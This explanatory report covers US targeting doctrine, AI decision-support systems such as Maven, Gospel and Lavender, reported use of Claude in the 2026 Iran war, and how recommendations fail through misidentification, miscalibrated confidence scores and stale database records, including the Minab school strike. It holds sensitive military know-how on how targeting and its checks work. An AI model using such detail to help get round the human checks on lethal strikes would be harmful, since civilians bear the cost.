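# AI-assisted targeting recommendations and accountability when military staff are cut

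## How a target is chosen and who is meant to check it

Military targeting means deciding which people, places and objects to attack, in what order and by what means. Armed forces have traditionally given this work to staffs of intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and weapons specialists, who build a case for each target and present it to a commander. Software now does a growing share of it. The software searches the available intelligence and produces targeting recommendations, which are proposals that a commander consider attacking a person, place or object. These often include a rank, a confidence score or a suggested weapon. People are supposed to check each recommendation before anyone fires.

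The best-documented case is the United States, where military commands use the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence feeds and plan strikes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022 an Army corps could do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters for American operations, had licences for the system. The Pentagon also cut specialists in civilian harm over 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 a missile strike killed at least 165 people at a school in Minab, Iran. *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis published by Just Security, reports that a preliminary US inquiry found American forces likely responsible and blamed outdated intelligence. Whether a smaller staff can check targets properly depends on what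 the checks involve.

### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the American targeting procedure as a cycle of six phases, which can overlap. A new edition replaced it in September 2024, and Just Security listed the same six phases in 2026. The doctrine is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, so a missing step needs an explanation and does not by itself prove wrongdoing.

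In the first phase, the joint force commander, who leads units from all the services, states the operation's objectives. The commander's guidance covers which kinds of target matter most, how staff must identify them, what actions staff may take against them, and who else may validate them. These instructions remain on record in written plans and orders.

Target development comes next, and most of the checking is meant to happen at this stage. Analysts study an enemy system, such as an air defence network, and identify the particular radar or depot whose loss would matter. They open an electronic target folder for each candidate, under an identifier from a national database, and use it to store the intelligence, planning and legal information they gather. The main database for foreign military sites has been the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s.

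Responsibility for the contents is split. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), since superseded, the Defense Intelligence Agency managed MIDB, while the command running the operation was responsible for developing its targets, even when it asked another organisation to produce the intelligence. Only accounts with a particular authorisation could alter the controlled records, and other intelligence producers had to send a change request to the organisation that owned the entry. An analyst who noticed that a building had changed hands might therefore have been unable to correct the record directly.

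A proposed target goes through two checks, which people often confuse. In target vetting, intelligence staff check that the information behind the target is accurate. Agencies such as the National Security Agency review the target's folder and comment on whether the target is what the command believes it is, and on what intelligence the United States would gain or lose by striking it. Their replies are the record of the check. According to a passage from the Pentagon's targeting manual that appears in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, a folder without collateral damage considerations is incomplete and cannot be vetted.

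Under the 2018 doctrine, vetting is optional and the agencies' answers do not bind commanders. Commanders request it for targets that they think carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sensibly argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave the riskiest targets with too little attention. But selective vetting only works if somebody already suspects that a target is risky, and a building that has been listed in a database for years as part of a naval base may arouse no suspicion.

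In target validation, a validation board or similar body checks that striking a vetted target serves the commander's aims and complies with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how troops may use force. Targets that pass move from the candidate list to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if a limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Validation depends heavily on the quality of the target folder. If a former barracks now houses a clinic but the folder still describes a barracks, the board can apply every rule correctly and still approve an attack on the clinic.

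The Joint Chiefs warned, in bold type, that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic damage to the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm a strike would cause to civilians and civilian property. The estimators must be trained and certified. They use models of how munitions behave and population density tables from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their estimate for each type of weapon under consideration goes into the target file. Under the 2018 doctrine, no casualty figure alone decides whether a strike goes ahead. If the expected harm exceeds the command's criteria for sensitive targets, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

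A collateral damage estimate is worthless if the target has been misidentified, even if the calculation is correct. Analysts who believe that a school is an unoccupied military building will expect a strike on it to kill few civilians.

Before the commander decides on a prioritised list of targets, the intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns, especially if much time has passed since validation. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the list, and staff turn the approved list into orders assigning targets to units. The list and the orders show who decided what.

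The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement wherever the staff recommend or decide on targets, rather than in a separate legal review phase. Such lawyers serve at every level of command, according to Just Security. They are a real check on a commander who wants to act unlawfully, but they are much less useful against a false entry in the target folder unless they ask how old the information is and who last confirmed it. Written legal advice, where it exists, shows whether they asked.

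In the fifth phase the units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. Staff are supposed to recheck whether each target still serves the objectives and whether its location is accurate. They also need positive identification, which means recognising a target from characteristics observed by sight, through its electronic emissions or by other technical means. Allies have differed over when this must happen. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy held that identification belongs to the execution phase only for targets that appear during operations. For a fixed building, identification at this stage may establish little more than that the structure at the coordinates is the one in the folder, without showing who uses it. Mission plans and mission reports record what the units knew when they fired.

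Combat assessment is the last step in the targeting cycle. Analysts estimate the damage to the target, judge how the weapons performed, assess collateral damage and recommend whether to strike again. Most of this work concerns whether the attack succeeded. A team that has little time, or has nobody assigned to assess civilian harm, can record a destroyed building as a success without learning who was inside.

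### Planned strikes and targets that appear during operations

The full sequence suits deliberate targeting, in which staff choose targets in advance and schedule action against them or hold a plan ready. Air operations normally need 72 hours of lead time, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Approval can take far longer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula recalls planners in the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria telling him they had waited more than 45 days for approval of a single target.

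Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become urgent, during current operations, usually within the 24-hour period already under way. Staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a means of attack, engage it and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence as in deliberate targeting but accept a less detailed description of the target, as long as staff have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of these steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process. An unexpected target may not have had a folder or been on any list until that day, so a second person has less to check and an investigator has less to read afterwards.

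People can take care even when time is short. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told the magazine that he was escorting an Army convoy in an F-16 in Afghanistan in 2010 when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. In his view, bombing the buildings would have been lawful, but no vehicles were exploding and the bombs would have wrecked neighbouring houses, so the two pilots held off. A gunship better suited to the task arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Cantwell could see the town and judge how much danger the convoy was in, which a headquarters working from a list usually cannot do.

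Deptula argues against slow approval. Early in the Afghan war, the rules required the four-star head of US Central Command to approve every bomb, and Deptula says the United States missed a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar as a result. Nobody can know how many lives that strike would have saved, but the harm from delay is real and is greatest for fleeting targets. It hardly applies to a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

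### No-strike lists

A no-strike list names places and other entities that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect from attack, including hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. A restricted target list names valid targets that forces may attack only within stated limits.

An attack on a site on the no-strike list is not always a violation of law, because NATO may list a site for policy reasons. Germany made this point in a reservation to the alliance's doctrine. It matters more to civilians that the law protects an unlisted school just as it protects a listed one. American doctrine calls for the list to be updated continuously, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it can be out of date. Commands can supplement the list by searching other data for civilian sites near the target, and they decide which data to search and how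 far out to look.

### What the law of war requires

Distinction, one of three duties that apply to every strike, requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A site's past use is therefore not enough to make it a target. When there is doubt about a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

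The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Because the test depends on what the attacker should have expected when deciding to attack, the death toll alone cannot establish whether the attack breached the rule.

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the duty of feasible precautions, which governs how targets are checked. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to make sure that the target is not civilian, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians as far as feasible, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They must take constant care to spare the civilian population, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions. Just Security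 argues that it includes, at a minimum, using reasonably current data.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it treats distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces. Just Security regards both the definition of a military objective and Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Accepting a duty as custom does not commit Washington to every phrase of the treaty, and there is one substantive difference. Just Security reads distinction as an objective rule, broken whenever the target turns out to be civilian, whereas on the American reading an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target to be military has complied. Compliance then depends almost entirely on whether the belief was reasonable, and the evidence for that is in the folder, the vetting replies and the record of who looked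 at what.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it gathers and analyses data and proposes options while a person keeps the formal decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define such systems as ones that take in many kinds of data, generate information for each user, let users build their own displays, share a common picture, connect with existing systems and automate some of the steps that carry out a decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some air defences have worked in roughly this way since the 1980s. The American Patriot and Aegis systems, for example, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own when their operators switch on the automatic mode.

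The formal line between the two is the human decision, and American commanders say they will keep to it. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026. That assurance covers who decides but not how much checking they do. An officer who approves a recommendation after a minute, with little checking, satisfies it as fully as one who spends a day with the folder.

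### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when a wrongful strike has occurred and nobody can make any person or institution explain it, answer for it or correct its cause. Explaining a strike means reconstructing how the target entered the system, who vetted and validated it, what harm they expected and who approved the strike. Answering for it means that an identifiable person or institution faces consequences, whether through discipline, prosecution, compensation or questioning by a legislature. Correcting the cause requires somebody with the authority and staff to change the record or procedure that produced the error.

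A government can manage one of these and fail at the others. Investigators might trace a strike to an old database entry and find no individual to blame. A court-martial might punish one officer while thousands of equally old entries stay in the database. Much also depends on what staff did before the strike. If they skipped vetting for a target because nobody thought it risky, the file will contain no vetting replies, and investigators will have to rely on what tired people remember of one target among hundreds.

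## How software produces a targeting recommendation

Staff use software in the targeting cycle mainly during target development, when they gather candidate targets, and later when they match weapons to targets. People tend to call all of this software "AI", but the programs do different jobs and fail in different ways. For this reason, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, want to drop the term from military debates as far as possible. Worries about bias in facial recognition, for example, hardly apply to a program that transcribes intercepted speech, which may misinterpret a local dialect. An investigator has a similar reason to ask which program produced each part of a recommendation, rather than whether "the AI" was wrong.

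### Recognising objects

Image-recognition software analyses drone video, satellite pictures and radar images. Engineers train a computer-vision model on pictures that people have labelled, and the model searches new images for similar patterns. When it finds one, it draws a box around the object and adds a label such as "vehicle", usually with a confidence score. If the software has data on where the camera was pointing, it can add coordinates. The Maven Smart System shows these boxes in yellow over live video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts remain responsible for confirming or rejecting the labels. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has overseen the recognition models, says they also help analysts spot abnormal activity in near real time, as *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New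 Defense Contract* (2026) reports.

How much a model helps identify targets depends heavily on how specific its labels are. A model that can only output "person" does not help tell a fighter from a child. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described an early case in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found it too hard to teach a model subclasses and settled for two labels, people and vehicles. Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, a difference that can come down to three pixels.

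Manson stresses that the models have improved since. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, Maven made correct identifications roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. These figures are old for this technology, so they are a better guide to which conditions cause trouble than to today's error rate.

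### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is a number, often a percentage, that expresses how strongly the model's calculations favour a label. A score of 90% means a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects it scores at 90% are labelled correctly. Testers have to establish calibration by comparing scores with known answers, and their result applies only to conditions like those of the test. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence scores stood at 90%. Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, said the model "was confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

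Even a good model raises many false alarms when real targets are rare, so its accuracy figures need careful reading. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 buildings in a district are military, and that a model flags 90% of the military buildings and 5% of the others. It will flag 90 military buildings and 495 civilian ones, so only about 15% of the flagged buildings will be military. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the model finds 90% of military buildings.

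A score also applies only to its own label, so a high score for "missile launcher" doesn't indicate who is standing next to the launcher or whether an attack would be lawful. When a recommendation rests on several inferences, the chance of error grows with each one. If three independent inferences each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%. A target that came from a database rather than a camera may have no detection score.

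### Fusing, ranking and choosing weapons

Data fusion combines records from many feeds into one entry for each place or object. The software compares positions, times and identifiers to estimate whether a radar return, an intercepted signal and an object marked in a drone video belong to the same launcher. Staff used to do this by hand, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that his colleagues had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Manson compares the fused picture to "Google Earth for war", a map on which each dot has coordinates, an elevation and a friendly or hostile label.

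Fixed sites can enter at this stage from MIDB, the database of foreign military sites, even if no camera has detected them. The United States had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fusion puts an old entry on the same map as that morning's drone footage but does not establish that the entry is still accurate. Three feeds may agree because they all copied the same old record. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), quotes Palantir as saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

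The software scores the fused entries and ranks them. Someone must first decide which kinds of target matter most, for instance by putting air-defence radars ahead of fuel depots, and how much each kind of evidence counts. Different weights will produce a different list from the same intelligence. Users can also set conditions in advance and receive an alert when incoming data meet them, a feature that Palantir advertises for MetaConstellation, a related product. A rank only compares candidates with one another, so the top entry may still be poorly supported.

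The software then pairs targets with weapons. It produces a ranked set of options based on the positions of the target and friendly units, and on limits such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven finds the unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action. These courses of action cover the direction of attack and the munitions. The right weapon also depends on what the commander wants to achieve. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that making a building temporarily unusable may require a different weapon from destroying its contents.

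Once a person approves a target, Maven can automatically send the target data and fire orders to artillery units. In May 2026, Palantir representatives described a similar process to the defence publication Janes, in which a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet, according to *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026).

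Large language models, the software behind chatbots, are used alongside all these stages. They take in reports, uploaded documents and the output of the other programs, and produce summaries, answers to questions and drafts. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that such models can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. The text they produce usually lacks even a confidence score, so a careful reader has to check it against the source reports. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in 2025 that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products.

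### Maven from 2017 to the war in Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work. Palantir became the main industry partner and built the interface, while other firms supplied recognition models and computing. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counts at least 21 companies that took part and perhaps as many as 70. "Maven" can now mean either the wider programme, which includes the image-recognition models, or the Maven Smart System, which displays their output along with other information.

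The Army's 18th Airborne Corps made the platform into a targeting tool. Its first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The corps then ran a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers and programmers worked together in 90-day cycles, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. When soldiers noticed a model doing worse as the weather changed, they could get the developers to improve it. The platform came to support the analyst who reviews an image, the person who chooses the target, the unit that fires and the analyst who examines the damage. Army leaders hoped that units, with many people sharing the work, would use it to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour.

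In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify threats. This was the first such public statement about particular American strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military had acknowledged one civilian death and sent the family a letter of condolence. When the journalists asked about AI, a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting process, and then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second answer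 is accurate, nobody can establish whether a faulty detection led to his death.

In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the platform a program of record, which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The number of users is less certain. Manson reported more than 25,000 accounts that month. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users by starting from 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Manson's figure deserves more weight because it does not depend on projecting a vendor's growth claim.

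The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs, Bloomberg reports, and sat between the incoming intelligence and the later stages of review. Manson had already found 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024, so the true number may be much higher. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes in Maven, compared with hours for staff in past conflicts.

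The pace then fell, and after three weeks it had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These totals do not show how much of the campaign Maven made possible. Manson says that the first day's total was not due to AI alone and that people had spent a great deal of time preparing for it. The Israeli military said that the two countries had put "thousands of hours" into identifying sites and building target lists. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance.

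### What is reported about Claude

Claude, Anthropic's language model, reached Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to military data. Palantir announced the arrangement in November 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Officials monitoring the seizure of Venezuela's president in early 2026 had Claude on their screens through the same platform, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*.

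Named officials have given few details about what Claude did in the Iran war. Admiral Cooper of Central Command mentioned only "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data in seconds. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. That is consistent with CSIS's account that Anthropic's models had powered all of the platform's language functions. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed Claude Opus was key to preparing the strikes.

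More specific accounts come mostly from people who spoke anonymously. Two people familiar with the pairing of Claude and Maven told the Washington Post that the combination was turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The Post also reported that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates, but it did not separate Claude's contribution from the other software's. The New York Times (2026), which drew on US officials for its report on the Minab inquiry, wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

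Other publications describe a larger role. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them, and get new lists from damage reports within minutes. According to Military Times, Claude ranks targets semi-autonomously and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but the article gives no source for this. If it is true, anyone reading the legal advice in a target file would need to know whether a lawyer wrote it or merely accepted Claude's draft.

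The accounts conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a model takes in 1,000 detections and returns the 20 that look most like missile batteries. It has largely determined which objects staff will examine, but none of them is formally a target until staff nominate and validate it.

Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS list tools for analysing uploaded files, building interactive assistants, writing small programs without code, and speeding up decisions on sharing intelligence with allies. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that "our products are integrated with Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). These sources don't show which functions Central Command used against Iran, and Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Post. The administration has since moved to replace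 Claude after a dispute over limits on its use. CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace it in Maven.

### Gospel and Lavender

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza drew wide attention to two other systems. One, Gospel, which journalists described in late 2023, uses drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and records of how people move to propose structures to attack, such as buildings, bridges and tunnels. Airwars reports that Israeli officers have compared it to a "mass assassination factory" because it produced targets so quickly.

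In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 described Lavender, software that marks people as potential targets, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Wood and colleagues summarise the reporting, Lavender combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person. It then recommends the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. The score measures how closely a person's behaviour matches a pattern, and some of that behaviour has innocent causes. In a bombarded city, for example, many civilians change address often. The number of people marked also depends on where somebody sets the threshold.

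At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people for their apparent links to Hamas. One intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The +972 report gave an error rate of about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The check assessed affiliation with Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

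The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Israel also maintains that a person must approve every attack, and has likened the software to a glorified Excel sheet. The military's and the officers' descriptions of the software are closer than they sound, since a database can contain scores. But their accounts of the checking conflict, because the 20 seconds the officers described is too short for any serious independent examination.

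Firm information remains scarce. Wood and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that knowledge of Lavender still came mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes. In March 2026 five people told the Washington Post that the Israeli military was also using Maven, though it was unclear how far Israel and the United States used it to run joint operations.

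### Ukraine and NATO

Maven's first major deployment came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American staff used it to look for Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". Manson says they avoided calling these targets because the United States did not want to become a direct participant in the war. In one case, Ukrainian forces received the location of what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher and hit it 18 minutes later. The information was good enough to fire on, and the same may be true when officials describe a language model's output as "points of interest".

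Results in Ukraine were mixed, because snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered the software. Ukraine also has its own decision-support system, Delta. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He and the other Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to the publication said they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator.

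NATO completed its purchase of an alliance version of Maven in March 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. A year later, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of the alliance's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, said NATO was introducing the system across its commands and that Norfolk would start integrating it in April or May (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). These accounts cover the system's purchase and installation, not its use in combat.

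### What the person at the screen sees

A recommendation looks simple to the person who has to approve it. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a map that shows potential targets in yellow and no-strike zones in blue. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user works in a single system to select a detected object, compare the aircraft or batteries that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. The website Flecto's notes on one demonstration describe a board on which each target moves from a "deliberate" or "dynamic" column to "in execution" and then "complete". One click puts an object on the board. The screen may also show warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence.

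Other people make most of the choices behind a targeting recommendation before the operator sees it. Engineers choose the labels a recognition model can assign, which determines whether it can distinguish a soldier from any other person. A setting hides detections with confidence scores below a certain level. The command decides which databases to connect and which kinds of target come first, and the software that pairs weapons with targets sorts the available weapons by criteria somebody wrote months earlier. Any written summary leaves out most of what was in the reports.

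The officer can reject the recommendation, ask for another or send it back, but the map gives little sign of what is missing from it. A clinic that nobody entered in the no-strike data has no blue box around it. To find out whether a building is still a barracks, the officer has to leave the map, open the underlying record, check its date and compare the record with a recent photograph.

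## How recommendations go wrong

An officer who opens the record behind a recommendation on the map may still not notice that the recommendation is wrong. Some errors are easy to see, such as an old date on a photograph, but others don't show on the screen. A model that works badly in snow draws the same yellow boxes as one that works well, and only someone with its test results would know about the problem.

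### Misidentified objects

Recognition software matches patterns of pixels, so it can mistake harmless things seen from the air for weapons. People watching the same video make the same mistake. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after American observers saw the aid worker loading water jugs into his car and believed they were containers of explosives.

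Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* compares this with an Israeli strike near the Lebanese border in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters after the family handled water jugs. It raises the possibility that software trained to spot car bombs matched both cars to an old threat. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that software recommended either car as a target, and Just Security concedes that outsiders cannot know.

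A reviewer can look for the point in the file where an inference replaced an observation. The observers in Kabul saw a man putting containers in a car and concluded that they held explosives. If the file records only that conclusion, later readers are unlikely to think of another explanation. The investigation into the strike cited confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Because of this bias, ten later entries in such a file may add very little to the first.

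### New terrain, weather and camouflage

A model trained on particular images can fail when the view of an object changes, even if the object itself stays the same. The overconfident Air Force model of 2021 failed this way. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well under perfect conditions. Its first data came from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the result doesn't show which change caused the failure.

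Engineers can sometimes reverse such a drop quickly. In Maven's first field trial, in 2017, the software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. After a few days it identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time, UAS Vision reports. A little over a week into the trial, after several software updates, accuracy had risen to around 80%. The model needs similar work whenever it is used somewhere new, so it depends on people there to notice the errors and engineers to fix them.

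Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures come from a time when the training data was heavily weighted towards deserts. Newer figures are hard to find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved its Maven models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it is describing its own product and gives no figures or description of the tests. CSIS also reports dramatic improvement, but relative to an exercise that measured how few people could do the work, not how often they were right.

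No public test shows how accurate Maven's recognition models are today, and none seems to measure how camouflage affects them, although Ukrainian drone makers describe camouflage as a serious problem for automatic targeting. NGA has started a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability, and legislators would have an obvious reason to request its results.

A reviewer examining a single strike can compare the image's season, terrain, sensor type and viewing angle with those in the model's last test. If nobody tested the model in similar conditions, its accuracy is unknown, whatever score the screen displays. A rise in analysts' corrections can also be a clue. If they rejected one detection in ten in August and four in ten after the first snow, the model is probably being used in conditions it can't handle.

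### Scores read as probabilities

A good detector can raise mostly false alarms when real targets are rare, as the earlier example of the 10,000 buildings showed. The size of this problem varies greatly from one area to another. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual system.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 buildings in an area are military. A detector correctly flags 90% of them, or 180, and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800 buildings, or 294. Only 180 of its 474 flags, or 38%, are correct.

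The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of buildings that are military, d is the proportion of military buildings the detector finds, and f is the proportion of other buildings it wrongly flags. If the same detector searches an area where half the buildings are military, about 97% of its flags will be right. In a residential district with 20 military buildings among 10,000, only about 6% will be right, although d and f are the same. A supplier who tests the detector on a range full of military equipment will get an impressive result that is a poor guide to how often its flags will be right in a city.

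An officer who sees "90%" beside a building will naturally take it to mean a nine-in-ten chance that the building is military. That would be badly wrong in this example, and it was wrong in the Air Force test for a different reason, since the model's scores bore little relation to its accuracy. A score has no established meaning unless someone has counted how many of the detector's earlier flags in the same kind of area turned out to be right.

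Staff who check the 474 flags properly should reject about three in five. If the approval log shows that they approved nearly all of them, either the area held far more military buildings than expected or the staff were not checking properly.

### Stale records

A stale record was once correct but no longer is, such as an entry that still lists a building as a barracks after it has become a clinic. The record stays wrong until a person or a program updates it.

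For American forces, the database is usually MIDB. The fullest public account of its condition is *Defense Intelligence* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found MIDB "unable to meet current needs". The system relied heavily on people to update records by hand, could not use machine learning, and lacked room for all the information that forces needed. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, planned no significant upgrades because it intended to replace the system.

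Updating target records takes staff time, so agencies have to choose which ones to update. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for low-priority places such as Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official says in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. In Iran, by comparison, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Software has made it much faster to use a record, but confirming that the record is accurate may still require a new photograph and an analyst with time to study it.

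Before the Iran war, analysts updated information on mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites until later, according to CNN's sources (Aydogan 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). This order makes sense for protecting pilots, since a missile launcher can shoot back and may have moved recently, but it is poor for protecting civilians, who are more likely to move into fixed sites such as old military buildings.

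A stale record contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, George Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress. The CIA had nominated the target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. An intelligence officer had its street address but not its coordinates, and estimated them with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. The officer mistakenly picked out the embassy, about 300 metres away.

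Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other sensitive places near those coordinates. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy placed it at its old address, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases, so the search found no cause for concern. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so places that were not targets received little attention.

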